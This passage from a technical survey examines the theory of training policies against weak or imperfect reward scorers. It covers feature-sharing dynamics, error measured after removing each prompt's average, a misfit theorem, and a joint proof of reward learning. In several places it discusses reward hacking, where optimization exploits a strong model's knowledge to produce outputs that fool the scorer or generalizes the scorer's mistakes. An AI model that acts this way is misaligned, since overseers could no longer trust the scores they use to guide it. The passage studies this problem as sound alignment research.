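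Strength could also help in a way that the lower bound on coverage leaves out, because that bound applies only to procedures that use nothing beyond the scores and the starting probabilities. A strong model may have learned which of two equally scored groups is the good one, and weak-to-strong generalization relies on the hope that training will draw on this knowledge. Training might equally use it to find outputs that fool the scorer. A theory would need a variable for the model's knowledge beyond the scorer's, and an explanation of why optimization uses that knowledge to find good outputs or to fool the scorer. The closest evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who conclude that a model's properties before reinforcement learning largely determine whether it can learn from weak rewards.

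### Training dynamics and outputs that never appear

Guarantees for the penalized optimum apply to a policy that training may never reach. Some of the scorer's errors are harmless because the model never writes the wrongly scored outputs.

Suppose training draws 1,600 outputs for each prompt, and the policy initially writes a certain kind of overrated output once in 100,000 attempts. Such an output has about a 1.6% chance of appearing for any one prompt. Over 10,000 prompts, it would appear about 160 times even if its probability never rose. A model that shares its parameters across prompts could learn the habit from those cases. Whether an error stays unexplored therefore depends on whether it follows a pattern that carries over across prompts.

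Shang and colleagues have the closest theory, but it covers a single prompt. When outputs share features, the logit of an output $y$ in their model changes at the rate

$$\sum_z \pi_t(z)\,\big(w(z)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[w]\big)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ gives each output's features. An output with a low score, or one that the policy hardly ever writes, can thus gain probability because its features resemble those of high-scoring outputs. Their guarantee about improbable errors allows for such overlap. Extending it to many prompts and sampled outputs would make it much more relevant to weak supervision, since that is how a policy would come to generalize a weak scorer's mistake.

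### Value instead of accuracy

The conclusion of a joint theory should be about the true reward of the final policy. Squared error is a poor substitute partly because it counts errors that don't affect the policy. For example, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither which output scores highest nor the penalized optimum. The relevant error is what remains after subtracting the average error for that prompt.

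Removing the average error resolves the earlier example, in which the student's scores were more accurate than the weak scorer's but led to a worse choice. The true values were (1, 0), the weak scores (−0.2, −0.5) and the student scores (−0.2, 0). With the average error removed, the mean squared error is 0.12 for the weak scorer and 0.36 for the student, so the scorer with the larger error is now the one that chooses worse.

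The misfit theorem still holds if the student fits the differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. The projection proof works the same way, with the average removed from every term. In the example, the student can represent only functions that are 0 on the second output. The weak scorer prefers the first output by 0.3, so the student learns (0.3, 0) and makes the right choice. This version is also closer to practice, because RLHF normally uses preference comparisons, which give information only about differences. But it still averages over the starting policy's outputs.

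### A joint proof for correct labels

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) come closest to a joint theory in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. They prove, in a single mathematical setting, how a neural network learns a reward and how good a policy that learned reward produces. Outputs are Gaussian vectors, and the true reward depends on one hidden direction through a polynomial with an upper limit. The labels are true rewards plus bounded random noise.

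1. The network's first layer learns the hidden direction from samples weighted by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $y$ is the label.
2. The output layer then fits the reward on fresh samples, with a weight that favours high rewards and depends on a second coefficient, $\beta_2$.
3. The policy is the exact KL-penalized optimum for the learned reward, with penalty $\beta_2$. For technical reasons, the proof restricts it to a bounded region.

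The weighting in the second step shifts the reward model's training towards the outputs that the policy will favour. The theorem bounds the gap in true reward between a target policy and the learned one. The bound has three parts, which come from using a different penalty from the target's, from the bounded region, and from errors in the learned reward. Like the corrected error above, the third part is unaffected by constant shifts.

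Harder optimization requires more data. If the reward has an ordinary quadratic peak, halving $\beta_2$ multiplies the sampling part of the bound by about 2.6, and offsetting that takes about 45 times as many samples. These figures leave out a coverage factor that also depends on $\beta_2$. The increase can be much larger if the weights come from a provisional reward model instead of the labels. For a network whose learned directions span ten dimensions, the general bound would require about 16,000 times as many samples. Higuchi and colleagues consider this a statistical cause of overoptimization.

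The first step has the opposite requirement, that the coefficient $\beta_1$ stay above a constant. Weighting high rewards too heavily before the network has found the right direction would let a few misleading samples dominate. This suggests that a developer should optimize gently at first and harder later.

Higuchi and colleagues do not model a weak scorer. Their label noise is random, so more data brings the learned reward closer to the true reward. With labels from a weak scorer, more data would bring it closer to the scorer's ratings instead, and the theorem would then bound the loss in those ratings, not in true reward.

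The misfit theorem might fill part of this gap. Once the first layer is fixed, the output layer is linear, so the functions it can learn form a convex set, as the projection proof requires. Apart from the penalty on large network weights, the proof could therefore apply to the weighted samples. Training would then remove the scorer's mistakes that the network cannot represent. The remaining error would be the weak scorer's error on high-scoring outputs, minus the misfit there. Neither theory bounds the scorer's error on those outputs, and it could grow as $\beta_2$ falls and the sample weights concentrate on the outputs the scorer rates highest.
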